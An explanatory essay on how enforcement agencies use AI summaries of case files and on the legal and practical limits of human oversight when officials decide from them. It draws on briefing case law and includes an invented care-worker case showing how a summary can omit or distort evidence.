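# Human oversight of AI summaries of evidence in administrative enforcement

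## Where AI summaries enter an enforcement case

In administrative enforcement, public agencies detect breaches of rules and impose consequences for them without going through a criminal court. A financial regulator may fine a bank or ban an adviser, and a licensing authority may take away a taxi driver's licence. A legislature gives the agency this power, an official uses it, and the person or firm can usually appeal to a tribunal or court. The consequences can be as serious as a criminal sentence, since a ban may end a career, but most of the procedure happens on paper, with someone at the agency reading a file and making the decision.

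Some agencies now use a large language model to summarize case files for the officials who read them. A large language model is a program that writes text using what it has learned, from a very large body of writing, about which words tend to follow which. The *case file* is the original complaints, statements, records and images on which the enforcement decision must rest. An *AI summary* is a shorter version of some or all of that file, written by a model. The *deciding official* is the person with legal power to make the decision, or the official who exercises that power for them.

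### One case, from complaint to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman complains to a financial regulator that her mortgage broker wrote a false income on her loan application. She fills in a web form and attaches some emails. If the complaint had come from another body, such as the lender or the police, officials would call it a referral and handle it in much the same way.

An official then does *triage*, a first review to decide whether the agency should close the case, pass it on or treat it as urgent. At this stage, the official may get a one-paragraph AI summary instead of the woman's four pages and her emails. Mistakes made this early are hard to find later. If the summary describes a quarrel over fees and leaves out the false income, the official may close the case, and the broker has no reason to object.

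If the case goes on, an investigator asks the broker for his records, interviews him and writes to other clients. The file may grow from a dozen pages to several thousand, and a model can produce a summary of each interview, a timeline, or an overview of the whole file. The agency then sends the broker a notice of its proposed decision, with reasons. At many agencies, the official who approves the notice did not investigate the case and works from a paper that colleagues prepared. A sentence from an AI summary can end up in that paper and then in the notice.

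The broker may then make *representations*, which are his case to the agency before it decides. Lawyers often write these and they can be long, so agencies have a reason to summarise them too. The model would then be shortening the broker's defence. The deciding official weighs everything and decides. A fine or a ban would be an *adverse decision*, one that harms the person concerned, and the broker could appeal against it. Appeal bodies differ in how far they re-examine the evidence, and staff may again use a model to prepare the papers. Some agencies merge these steps. Where somebody is in danger, an official may act first and hear from the person under investigation afterwards.

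### How a model produces a summary

Software sends the model a prompt made up of instructions ("summarise this complaint in 200 words and list the dates") and the text of the file. The model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, picking a likely continuation of all the text before it. It composes new sentences, and may merge two passages, reorder events or replace a witness's word with another.

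A model can take in only so much text at once, and a large file may exceed the limit or cost too much to process whole. Developers commonly split the file into parts, have the model summarise each part, and then have it summarise the summaries. Alternatively, they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software indexes the file's passages, searches for those that best match a question, such as what the broker knew about his client's income, and puts only those into the prompt.

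DRCF (2026) reported that one British regulator built such a system to process internal forms and free-text attachments. The DRCF is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications share what they learn. Tying the model's answer to passages retrieved from real documents makes invented content rarer but does not eliminate it. The search also adds a risk, because a passage it misses never reaches the model and so cannot appear in the summary.

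An older way to shorten a file is to copy out extracts. Suppose another of the broker's clients wrote, "I think he filled in the income box, but it may have been his assistant." Someone making extracts either copies that sentence or leaves it out, whereas a language model may write that the client saw the broker fill in the box. Extracts can also mislead through selection, but a reader can find each one by searching the file for its words, and its author, who is outside the agency, can answer questions about it. To check a generated sentence, the reader has to find the passages it came from and compare the meaning.

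### Why agencies want summaries

The most obvious reason to use AI summaries is to save reading time. Ofsted, which inspects schools and children's services in England, surveys parents and learners at each inspection. In *Ofsted tests AI to review parents’ and pupils’ survey responses*, Chantler-Hicks cited former inspectors as saying that an inspection may bring in between 10 and 1,000 responses, and that a lead inspector typically spends about an hour and a half sifting them on Tuesday night. What the inspector finds can strongly affect what the inspection focuses on during its second day.

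The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, is under pressure from the number of firms it oversees. In *Showing our workings*, Pritchard (2026), the FCA's deputy chief executive, put its staff at around 5,500 and the firms it regulates at over 35,000, with another 60,000 businesses due to come under it in the next few years. The FCA expects to take these on without adding staff. Pritchard also reported that one kind of document review had fallen from about three hours to 30 minutes, and the handling of the lowest-risk cases from an average of four hours to six minutes. She credited data, AI and improved systems together, so the figures do not measure how much time AI summaries save. She did not say how often the six-minute process gets a case wrong.

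Caseloads are growing at many complaint bodies, and AI is part of the reason at some of them. The European Ombudsman, who looks into complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. European Ombudsman (2026) attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help. Full inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492, which suggests that much of the extra work was sifting complaints. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received over 30,000 complaints between January and March 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. Australia's workplace tribunal estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years, and The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*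 names AI-assisted claims as one cause.

Other counts fit the story less well. Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* reported that the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, took a record 3,496 new complaints in the last quarter of 2025, 37% more than a year before. The count alone does not establish the cause. Over the same period, complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, fell from 68,400 a quarter to 47,300. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* linked the drop to new rules under which professional representatives pay £250 for each case beyond their first ten in a year. Fees can evidently reduce complaints by more than any increase from AI. The ombudsman for the health service and government departments in Britain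 is only now starting research into what drives demand, according to PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*.

Complaints and replies are also getting longer. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, reported that in a small sample of cases, up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments appeared to come wholly or largely from AI. Some cited laws or past decisions that did not exist, and caseworkers had to check them. In the most extreme cases, claims companies and lawyers responded to a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Harris did not want people to stop using these tools, which help those who struggle with English or with writing. The service made the same point to an FCA review of AI, adding that good use can represent a consumer's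 complaint more fairly.

Regulators must still investigate fairly and consider every submission, however its sender produced it, as Etherington (2026) pointed out in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem*. A complainant can use AI to produce a detailed reply within minutes, and the regulator has to spend staff time on each one. Atkinson (2026), her colleague at the law firm Kingsley Napley, concluded in *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* that regulators will need AI of their own, both to summarise long submissions and to sort complaints before a person sees them. He conceded that the evidence of rising volumes is so far anecdotal.

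Officials can also shorten files without summaries. Etherington recommended page limits, templates and an early request that the complainant say what the dispute is about, and she noted that officials need not answer every point. These measures leave the wording to the person who sent the file. She also warned that polished writing is no longer a sign of careful thought, so officials should rely more on documents from the time of the events. An AI summary may make that harder, because the model can turn both a muddled but truthful letter and a fluent, padded one into the same even prose.

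### What agencies use now

Ofsted has published the fullest account of such a tool. *Survey Summarisation Tool*, a public record dated July 2026, describes how an inspector uploads a spreadsheet of survey responses and GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, returns an overall summary, a list of themes with a score for how common each one is, and possible safeguarding concerns. The inspector edits the text and may save parts of it as inspection evidence. A head teacher's career can depend on the result of an inspection, although an inspection is not a penalty.

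Ofsted began its tests with 800 made-up responses and ten inspectors, then moved to real surveys from finished inspections, each with 24 to 316 responses. The summaries did not single out protected groups for negative treatment, but the themes did not always reflect the diversity of the responses. The developers changed the prompts and report an improvement. They also plan to switch off some functions when too few people have responded, because the model may then elaborate on the little it has. For the next stage, on 20 to 30 live inspections in summer 2026, Ofsted planned to give the tool only to quality assurance inspectors and withhold its output from the inspectors making the judgement.

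Ombudsman schemes mostly put things right for complainants rather than punish, but they work from the same kind of file. According to EWOSA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, staff at South Australia's energy and water ombudsman use AI to summarise information, draft reports and look for patterns in complaint records, and they check the results. The ombudsman's online form also uses AI to ask complainants follow-up questions and suggest clearer wording, so the software affects the evidence before any official opens a file.

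The four regulators in the DRCF have tried a wider range of tools. Their staff write prompts that tell the model to keep to facts and draw no conclusions, and some of the regulators grade its answers pass or fail against reference answers. Several of the trials aim to find breaches and do not involve summaries of complaints. For instance, the competition regulator built AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to go through online purchases as a customer would and record hidden charges. It has since opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred more.

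The FCA has said most about its plans. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech to a technology industry conference in June 2026, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), spoke of exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. By October the FCA was planning to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. At a City of London dinner on 22 October, Rathi argued that writing more rules is too slow an answer to new threats (Lyon (2026), *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*). The draft of the speech also suggested that agents could review cases, combine firms' returns and intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Rathi gave no timetable, and he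 left judgements about AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the wider financial system to human specialists.

Other public bodies have gone further and use AI to summarise material in individual cases. In Britain, one tool summarises referrals about people the authorities may bar from working with children or vulnerable adults, and another summarises asylum interviews. In the United States, immigration officers receive AI summaries of tips from the public.

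### The signature and the summary

Agencies that publicly describe these tools tend to promise that people will still make the decisions. Harris wrote that "our decisions will remain human", and EWOSA rules out final decisions by AI. There is no particular reason to doubt these promises, but they cover only the final decision. The official who signs the broker's ban bases her decision on what she has seen, and if she has seen a summary, the model's output determined much of that.

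Ofsted lists two related risks of its own tool: a significant comment might not show up in the output, and an inspector might give the matter less weight because they trust the AI's judgement of what is most important. Colin Richards, a former inspector, asked Chantler-Hicks whether AI would pick up significant comments that only a few people had made. The same worry applies to enforcement, where the *critical fact*, the one that could change the decision if the official knew it, may appear in only one of four hundred emails.

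Ofsted says an inspector will still read every response. This is a real safeguard, but it uses some of the time the tool was meant to save. If an agency drops the rule to recover that time, its officials will sign decisions on files that no person has read in full.

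## Who is responsible when an official decides from a summary

Officials signed decisions on files they had not read long before anyone used a language model. Ministers and agency heads rely on briefings, and people who lost money, land or a business have challenged the practice in court. Judges in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand mostly accepted it, and worked out what a briefing must contain and what the official must still do in person. Most of these cases are decades old and concern summaries written by people, but lawyers arguing about an AI summary would begin with them.

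### The Kansas City stockyards

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture cut the commissions that market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court four times. Three of the rulings bear on how an official may use the work of subordinates.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture fixing the fees of market agencies, which the statute allowed only after a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the evidence, an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument, and the Secretary had signed the order. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. A lower court refused to look into the allegation. Chief Justice Hughes held that it had to, because an order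 made in that way would be void. He wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Congress had given the power to the Secretary and not to his department as a whole, so one official could not examine the evidence while another, who had not considered it, made the findings. An examiner could still take evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, provided that the officer who made the findings considered and appraised the evidence behind them.

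The Secretary stated in his order that he had given "careful consideration" to the entire record. The US Supreme Court did not accept this as proof, because an official could then satisfy the statute just by claiming to have considered the record. The same objection applies to a standard line in a decision letter that says an official has reviewed the file.

When the case went back, the Secretary testified. The record held about 10,000 pages of oral evidence and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had read parts of it to get the general sense, and had taken the agencies' written arguments and a transcript of the oral argument home to read. He had also discussed the case with the Bureau of Animal Industry, the part of his department that had presented the case against the agencies. The Bureau had drafted 180 findings of fact. He changed a few of the rates and signed. He described the order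 as his "own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's staff.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court assumed that the Secretary of Agriculture had understood the evidence well enough, but still struck down his order setting the rates market agencies could charge. The agencies had received no statement of the government's case and saw the findings only when the order arrived. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that a right to be heard includes a reasonable opportunity to know the other side's claims and to meet them. After private talks with the prosecuting side, the Secretary had adopted the findings it wrote, which Hughes called "a vital defect". When the Court refused the government's request for a rehearing, it added that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence.

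The agencies' lawyers also argued that when evidence supports more than one inference, a subordinate who analyses it must present both sides and leave the choice to the person with the power to decide. The US Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected this argument, but it is a very good description of what a summary for a deciding official should do.

The department then served its old findings on the agencies as a draft, took new evidence from them and set the same level of fees for the years in dispute. The government asked the lower court to distribute the money it had impounded during the dispute according to the new order, which the agencies contested. They questioned the Secretary in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted, and stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in their favour. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court upheld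 the order, and Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have had to answer such questions. He reasoned that nobody may question a judge this way, because it would destroy judicial responsibility, and that an official who decides cases in a similar manner deserves the same respect. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) later allowed an exception where there is a strong showing of bad faith.

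The three rulings are in tension. An official must consider the evidence, but a court will seldom ask whether she did, and much of what the judges knew in 1938 came from the kind of testimony they ruled out in 1941. Seeing the proposed findings in time to answer them is the more dependable protection for someone facing a decision based on a summary. But Hughes stressed that the statute required a full hearing and that the Secretary's task resembled a judge's, so an agency that closes a complaint or sends a warning letter may not owe anyone this kind of hearing.

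### Ministers and their briefings

British courts have asked whether the person named in the statute has to decide at all. During the Second World War, a civil servant signed an order requisitioning a factory that belonged to Carltona Ltd, a food company. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* quotes Lord Greene's explanation that ministries had made thousands of requisitions and no minister could attend to each one personally. In law, the official's decision was the minister's own. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so no power is delegated. Greene also described Parliament as a check on this arrangement, because the minister answers to it, including for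 giving important work to an official too junior to do it competently.

Under *Carltona*, a civil servant may decide for a minister but must still consider what the minister would have had to consider. A regulator or licensing council outside a government department usually cannot rely on the case and needs a delegation under its own statute.

*Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1967) concerned a board that fixed the areas from which competing dairy companies could take milk and cream. A committee of its members held a public hearing and sent the full board a report with recommendations, but the report did not describe what the witnesses had said. The board adopted the recommendations with little change, and some farmers challenged the decision. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, quashed it. The court accepted that a board may appoint someone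 else to hear evidence, and that an accurate summary may be enough if it adequately discloses the evidence and arguments. But this board had received only the committee's conclusions, so it had not heard the farmers.

Many short AI summaries give an official a conclusion without the evidence behind it. An official who reads "Three clients say the broker inflated their incomes" cannot tell that one client watched him fill in the form, another heard about it from a neighbour and the third is guessing.

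The closest precedent for an AI summary that omits evidence is an Australian case involving a mining company, Peko-Wallsend. The company had found uranium in the Northern Territory, on land that Aboriginal claimants were seeking. The commissioner who reported on the claim misunderstood where the deposit lay, partly because the company had been guarded about the location, and so did not appreciate what the company stood to lose. The company wrote to earlier ministers to correct the mistake. His department's briefing to a new minister omitted the correction, and he decided to grant the land.

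In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), the High Court of Australia agreed that this decision could not stand. Chief Justice Gibbs said that a minister "cannot be expected to read for himself all the relevant papers" and may reasonably rely on a summary. His officials may leave out an insignificant fact, but if they leave out a material fact that he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider it and has not decided according to law. It was enough that the department held the letters and the minister decided without them, so nobody had to prove that whoever wrote the briefing was careless or dishonest.

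A minister is "bound to consider" a matter only if the statute says so, or if the statute's subject, scope and purpose imply it. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Secretary of State for Health* (2005). Ministers had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy suspected of damaging the liver, and sellers complained that the briefing had not properly presented the evidence of a leading expert on complementary medicine. One defence was that civil servants knew about the expert, and that their knowledge counted as the minister's. Lord Justice Sedley firmly rejected that. He held that a minister must personally know, or be told, enough to ensure that nothing he is legally obliged to consider is left out. But a minister need not know everything relevant, and the sellers lost because the law did not oblige the minister to consider the missing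 material.

Under Sedley's reasoning, someone with the power to decide must have known what an email in the case file said, at least in substance. The agency cannot defend its decision by pointing out that the email was in the file, or in the text that its software sent to the model.

Where a statute requires an official to consider submissions, courts may expect more of her. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to "consider" public submissions about protecting an Aboriginal heritage site from a planned bridge. Custom restricted some of the material to women, so the minister, a man, had a female staff member read it. The judges held that he had not considered it, because considering a submission means applying one's own mind to its contents. Staff could sort the submissions and help to condense them, but could not consider them for him. If an agency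 uses a model to shorten the broker's written defence, his lawyers will probably cite this case.

### What the summary has to bring the official

These judgments suggest that an official may decide from a summary if it covers everything the law requires her to consider. In an enforcement case, this will usually include the evidence for and against each part of the alleged breach, the representations, and any factors that the statute lists for setting a penalty.

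In the broker's case, one client wrote in an email that the broker's assistant may have been responsible for the false income. This bears on whether the broker committed the breach at all, so an official who never learns of it has not properly considered the question before her. The summary might instead leave out a letter from a former client praising the broker's honesty. A lenient official might have reduced the fine because of the letter, which makes it a critical fact. But if the statute does not require her to consider it, the omission can change the outcome without making the decision unlawful. The legal test therefore covers fewer omissions than an agency should want to prevent. An appeal body that re-examines the evidence can correct decisions affected by the other omissions, but a court usually cannot.

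*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to British government lawyers by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains why. In judicial review, the procedure for challenging a public body's decision in court, judges typically ask whether the official stayed within her powers, followed a fair procedure, took account of the right considerations and reached a reasonable result, not whether the decision was right. Witnesses rarely give oral evidence, and courts do not ordinarily order the agency to hand over documents. They rely instead on the agency's duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully the facts relevant to the issues. So if the broker claimed in an English court that the official had overlooked the email, the agency could hardly meet that duty without disclosing that she had worked from an AI summary. This partly makes up for the claimant's being unable to cross-examine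 her.

The test is easier to apply after a decision than before it. Peko-Wallsend could point to what was missing from the briefing because it knew what its own letters said. An official who has only a summary cannot tell whether it contains everything the law requires.

A duty to give reasons can expose some of these failures. Sales notes that public bodies have no general duty to explain their decisions, but that a statute may impose one and that the law usually implies one when the decision resembles a court's. In a case about prison terms, the House of Lords said that the Home Secretary must show "how his mind is working". Courts also resist justifications that an agency produces after the decision. An official who copies a paragraph of an AI summary into a penalty notice has adopted it as her reasoning, and may have trouble defending it if she does not know what it is based on.

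The official must also have made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer had entered some details into a system that generated a standard letter stating that Mr Pintarich could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000 by a certain date. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process that ends in a conclusion, as well as some outward expression of it, and that the officer had never concluded that the office should give up the interest.

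Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automation and that people must be able to rely on what an agency has plainly told them. His worry seems justified, because under the majority's approach an agency can send a letter by machine and then disown it if it favours the recipient. On either view, an official who reads an AI summary and makes up her mind has made a decision, but an official who releases a machine-drafted notice without reading it may not have.

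### Is a model like a subordinate?

The simplest argument for treating human and AI summaries alike is that the official's duty does not depend on who condensed the file. In *Peko-Wallsend* the judges asked what had reached the minister, and it made no difference why the briefing was incomplete. The same reasoning would have led to the same result if a model had written the briefing. This approach protects the person affected, because an agency cannot excuse an unlawful decision by blaming its software.

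Summaries written by people can also be flawed. Civil servants wrote the briefing in *Peko-Wallsend*, and the findings in the stockyards case came from the prosecuting side. A model has no career that depends on the outcome, although an investigator who picks the documents or writes the instructions can easily reintroduce bias. Sales adds that designers can program automated systems to leave a good audit trail. An agency can store the exact instructions, documents and output for every case. In the stockyards case, by contrast, the agencies' lawyers complained that the Secretary of Agriculture's talks with the Bureau had not been recorded.

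The case against the analogy starts from what judges assumed about subordinates. Hughes wrote of "competent" ones, and Greene expected ministers to choose officials senior enough for the work. A civil servant who writes a briefing has training and some grasp of the statute's purpose, and she risks her job if she conceals something. The deciding official can ask her what she left out. A model will also answer that question fluently, but it generates the answer from the question and whatever documents are in the prompt, so it may be wrong about why an earlier summary left something out. The agency can reconfigure or withdraw a model, but it can't make one careful by threatening discipline.

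A model also has no legal power to decide. *Carltona* concerns officials who answer to a minister, and extending it to software would be a large step for a court. Legislatures can authorize computers to decide, as Australia's has for certain decisions in its welfare system. Without such a law, an agency's decisions may be open to challenge if its summaries settle cases in practice. Suppose triage staff close every complaint that the model describes as a dispute about fees, without looking further. A complainant could argue that the staff had handed their discretion to a machine, and Sales lists improper delegation among the grounds on which courts set decisions aside.

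AI summaries also create a problem of scale. A careless caseworker spoils only her own files, and her colleagues may notice that her briefings differ from theirs. A model that tends to turn "I think he did" into "he did" may do so in thousands of cases, and every official who might have noticed is reading summaries with the same fault. Sales observes that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has produced a substantial number of decisions. Judicial review usually proceeds one claimant at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding such a pattern. A repeated fault is easier to correct than scattered human errors, though, because once somebody finds it, the agency can fix the system and go back through the affected files, provided that it kept them.

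On balance, the analogy with a minister's briefing holds for whether a decision is lawful, because the person affected is entitled to the same consideration whoever or whatever prepared the papers. It is a bad guide to how much checking an official can reasonably skip. A minister who trusts a briefing relies on the training and honesty of the person who wrote it. With a model, the agency needs other grounds for trust, such as test results on files like its own and an easy way to check the summary against the original documents.

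This area of law may change. Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions* reports that the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, is to review how public bodies use AI in their decisions. The Commission called creating a legal framework for automated decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law".

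### The official, the agency and the supplier

People who say that an official "remains responsible" may mean that she has the legal power to decide, has to explain the decision, or deserves the blame if it goes wrong. Keeping these meanings apart helps because several people contribute to a decision based on an AI summary, and they control different things.

The deciding official owes the affected person her own judgement. She has to consider what the statute requires, read or have a proper account of the representations, go back to the file when the summary leaves a point unclear, and give reasons she can support. In New Zealand, the Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), a guide for leaders of regulatory bodies, treats it as a warning sign when a regulator cannot explain how an AI output informed a decision or why staff accepted it. If a court finds the decision unlawful,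 the official is not normally personally liable. The claim is against the agency or the minister, and the agency usually has to decide again.

The agency's leaders choose the tool, set the caseload and decide whether an official can open the file from the screen where she reads the summary. Only they can see how often the summaries are wrong, because an error rate does not show up in a single case. The Ministry for Regulation tells them to name an owner for each use of AI, give staff a way to raise problems, and let people request human review when AI has influenced an outcome. It also wants regular checks on how the human reviewers behave, because they can come to accept what a machine gives them. Leaders should be able to pause or withdraw a system.

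One of the ministry's examples is Hutt City Council, near Wellington, whose staff use AI to summarise submissions and correspondence when they sort compliance cases. A governance group oversees the programme, and authorised officers make the statutory decisions and can override the tool. The council assumed AI would save each person about 30 minutes a day, and tracked this through usage data and surveys. The published results cover speed, staff confidence and productivity but include no error rate for the summaries, even though the officers remain accountable for whatever the summaries miss.

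The supplier knows most about the model and least about the case. There may be more than one, since a contractor often builds the tool on a model that another company trained. The Ministry for Regulation advises agencies to secure what they need by contract:

- performance measures, and the right to audit against them
- continuing monitoring and reports
- terms for updating the system and for retiring it
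- access to the agency's outputs, and help with moving them, if the relationship ends.

The clause on updates is especially important because a later version of a model may summarize the same complaint differently from the version the agency tested.

The ministry accepts that vendors rarely let customers see a model's internal workings, and suggests judging a system by its outputs. But where AI informs decisions about people's rights, it says a vendor should be able to explain why the system produces those outputs, in terms that decision-makers understand. If this is taken literally, few suppliers of large language models could explain why a summary left out a particular sentence. An agency could instead ask for evidence of which kinds of file the model handles badly, then test whether the model has the same weaknesses on the agency's own files.

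### Where the blame lands

The New Zealand guidance states that accountability stays with the "legally authorised decision-makers", not with the tool or the vendor. This is legally correct, but it can be unfair to the person who signs. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up taking the blame despite having limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. Accounts of both dwelt on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the machinery had shaped what the operators could see and do.

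An enforcement agency could unintentionally blame an official for a mistake that its own procedures made likely. For example, its officials might have ten minutes to decide each case from an AI summary and have to tick a box confirming that they have reviewed the evidence. An official misses one email out of four hundred, and a trader loses his licence. The agency finds the ticked box and sends her on a training course, but keeps the summary tool and the ten-minute limit.

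There are reasonable objections to applying Elish's idea about cockpits to offices. An official does not have to react to alarms within seconds, and if she can open the file and refuse to sign, she has more control than the operators in Elish's examples had. The trader also needs someone to answer for the decision, and nobody will if the official, her managers and the software company can each blame the others. Elish's worry therefore applies most where the agency has denied officials the means of control, such as the original documents or the time to read them. When a summary has misled an official, it seems fair to hold her responsible for what she could have found in the conditions she was given, and to hold her managers responsible for those conditions.

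Something similar can happen between an agency and its supplier. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, concluded that technology companies that develop AI have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to those who deploy it. It found that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

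According to the committee's notice about its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), much of this happens because British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly once a system is in use, which leaves the responsibility on users rather than designers. The committee wants a new statute requiring everyone in the supply chain to carry out due diligence, graded by their role and the gravity of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval in advance. The committee also said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement, which bears on data protection law as well as on the crumple zone. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the report contains 20 formal recommendations, and nothing changes unless the government accepts them.

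Two months earlier, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, had been less concerned. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce found the private law of England and Wales largely able to deal with harm from AI through existing rules on contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation. The taskforce asked whether an injured person would have a legal claim, while the committee asked whether the law gives developers enough reason to prevent the injury.

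Neither answer helps the broker much. His main remedy for an unlawful ban is an appeal or judicial review, both of which are directed at the regulator. If he sued the model's developer, he would have to show that it owed him a duty and that the missing sentence, not the regulator's failure to check, had caused his loss. The amount the regulator could recover from the supplier would depend largely on their contract, and a term disclaiming the accuracy of the output might leave the regulator with the whole cost.

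The committee's description of the weak deployer fits some enforcement bodies better than others. A national financial regulator can negotiate terms or refuse a contract, but a small council that licenses taxis may have to accept a standard one. A statutory duty on suppliers to test their products and disclose known faults would help the council. The council would still have its own work to do, because a supplier cannot know which facts matter under the licensing statute or which sentence in a driver's letter might save his licence.

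## How summaries omit and distort evidence

An AI summary can mislead an official in three ways. An *omission* is a critical fact in the case file that is missing from the summary. A *framing error* is misleading wording, order or emphasis, even though a reader could trace every statement to the file. An *unsupported statement*, often called a hallucination, has no basis in the file.

The Home Office has measured errors in its AI summaries of asylum interviews, but most published error rates come from medicine, where models summarise patients' records or write up their conversations with doctors. The comparison is useful because professionals in both fields rely on the text to make serious decisions about people, but it is imperfect because medical records rarely contain an accusation and a denial.

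### A care worker's file

In an invented case, a residential home reports a care worker, Ms Hale, to the authority that decides who may work with vulnerable adults. The home alleges that on the evening of 4 March she shouted at a resident, Mr Field, and wrenched his arm. The file contains five documents:

- Mr Field's daughter writes that she was on the phone to her father that evening and heard a woman shouting at him. "I think it was Ms Hale."
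- Another care worker states that Mr Field told her the next morning that Ms Hale had grabbed his arm.
- The deputy manager states that she saw a bruise on his arm, and that Ms Hale has been short with residents before.
- Ms Hale denies touching him. "He's very deaf and I may have raised my voice to him sometimes, but I wasn't at work that night."
- A photograph of the staff rota shows Ms Hale off duty on 4 March and an agency worker covering Mr Field's corridor.

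An official who reads all five will notice that only Mr Field claims to have seen Ms Hale in the building. The rota gives the official something to check, though it does not clear Ms Hale, because staff swap shifts and Mr Field named her. The official can ask for the home's sign-in records and the name of the agency worker, and would be unlikely to ban Ms Hale before getting the answers.

Suppose that she instead receives this summary:

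> Three witnesses support the allegation that Ms Hale shouted at Mr Field and wrenched his arm on 4 March. His daughter heard the shouting, a colleague reports that he named Ms Hale, and the deputy manager saw a bruise. Ms Hale denies touching him and says she was not at work.

The summary omits the rota, so Ms Hale's denial appears unsupported. She has an obvious reason to lie, and three witnesses contradict her. If the official only has to decide what is more likely than not, the official may well impose a ban. Nobody looks for the agency worker, who may still be caring for Mr Field.

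Now suppose that the model includes the rota but changes something else:

> The rota lists Ms Hale as off duty on 4 March. However, Ms Hale, who denies touching Mr Field, admits raising her voice to him. His daughter heard the shouting, a colleague reports that Mr Field named Ms Hale, and the deputy manager saw a bruise.

The official knows about the rota this time, but she also has what looks like a confession. The summary leaves out Ms Hale's "may have" and "sometimes", and her explanation that Mr Field is deaf. It puts the admission next to the events of 4 March, so the admission seems to be about that evening. The official may conclude that the rota is wrong, since Ms Hale seems to admit being there. Or she may accept the rota and still warn or ban Ms Hale for habitually shouting at residents, which nobody alleged.

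### Evidence that never reaches the model

The model that left out the rota may never have received it. Software that extracts only text gets nothing from a photograph. If the tool searches the file for passages about shouting and injuries, a grid of names and shifts may not match. A long file may also exceed the model's input limit.

Doctors in San Diego tried a tool that summarises patients' notes, and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten physicians' comments on 147 of its summaries. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), including the summary itself. Twenty-seven comments concerned technical limits of this kind, and one physician complained that the summary covered only two notes.

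Newer models accept much longer inputs. Kahl and colleagues give a limit of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1, enough for a file of several hundred pages. They warn that longer inputs cost more and can make the output more confused. A higher limit also doesn't help when the software skips a photograph.

### Facts lost in compression

Any summary has to leave out most of the file, so it can omit a fact even when the model was given it. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to compare the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the summaries that doctors had written. Nearly two thirds of the sentences in the notes had no counterpart in the summaries. Choosing which sentences to keep is hard. The rota mentions neither shouting nor an injury, so a model could easily treat it as routine paperwork unless its instructions make clear that the case depends on who was in the building.

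The San Diego tool gave the model the same instructions in every department, although emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things. Kahl and colleagues think this contributed to the omissions. An agency that uses one prompt for both assault allegations and medication errors may have the same problem.

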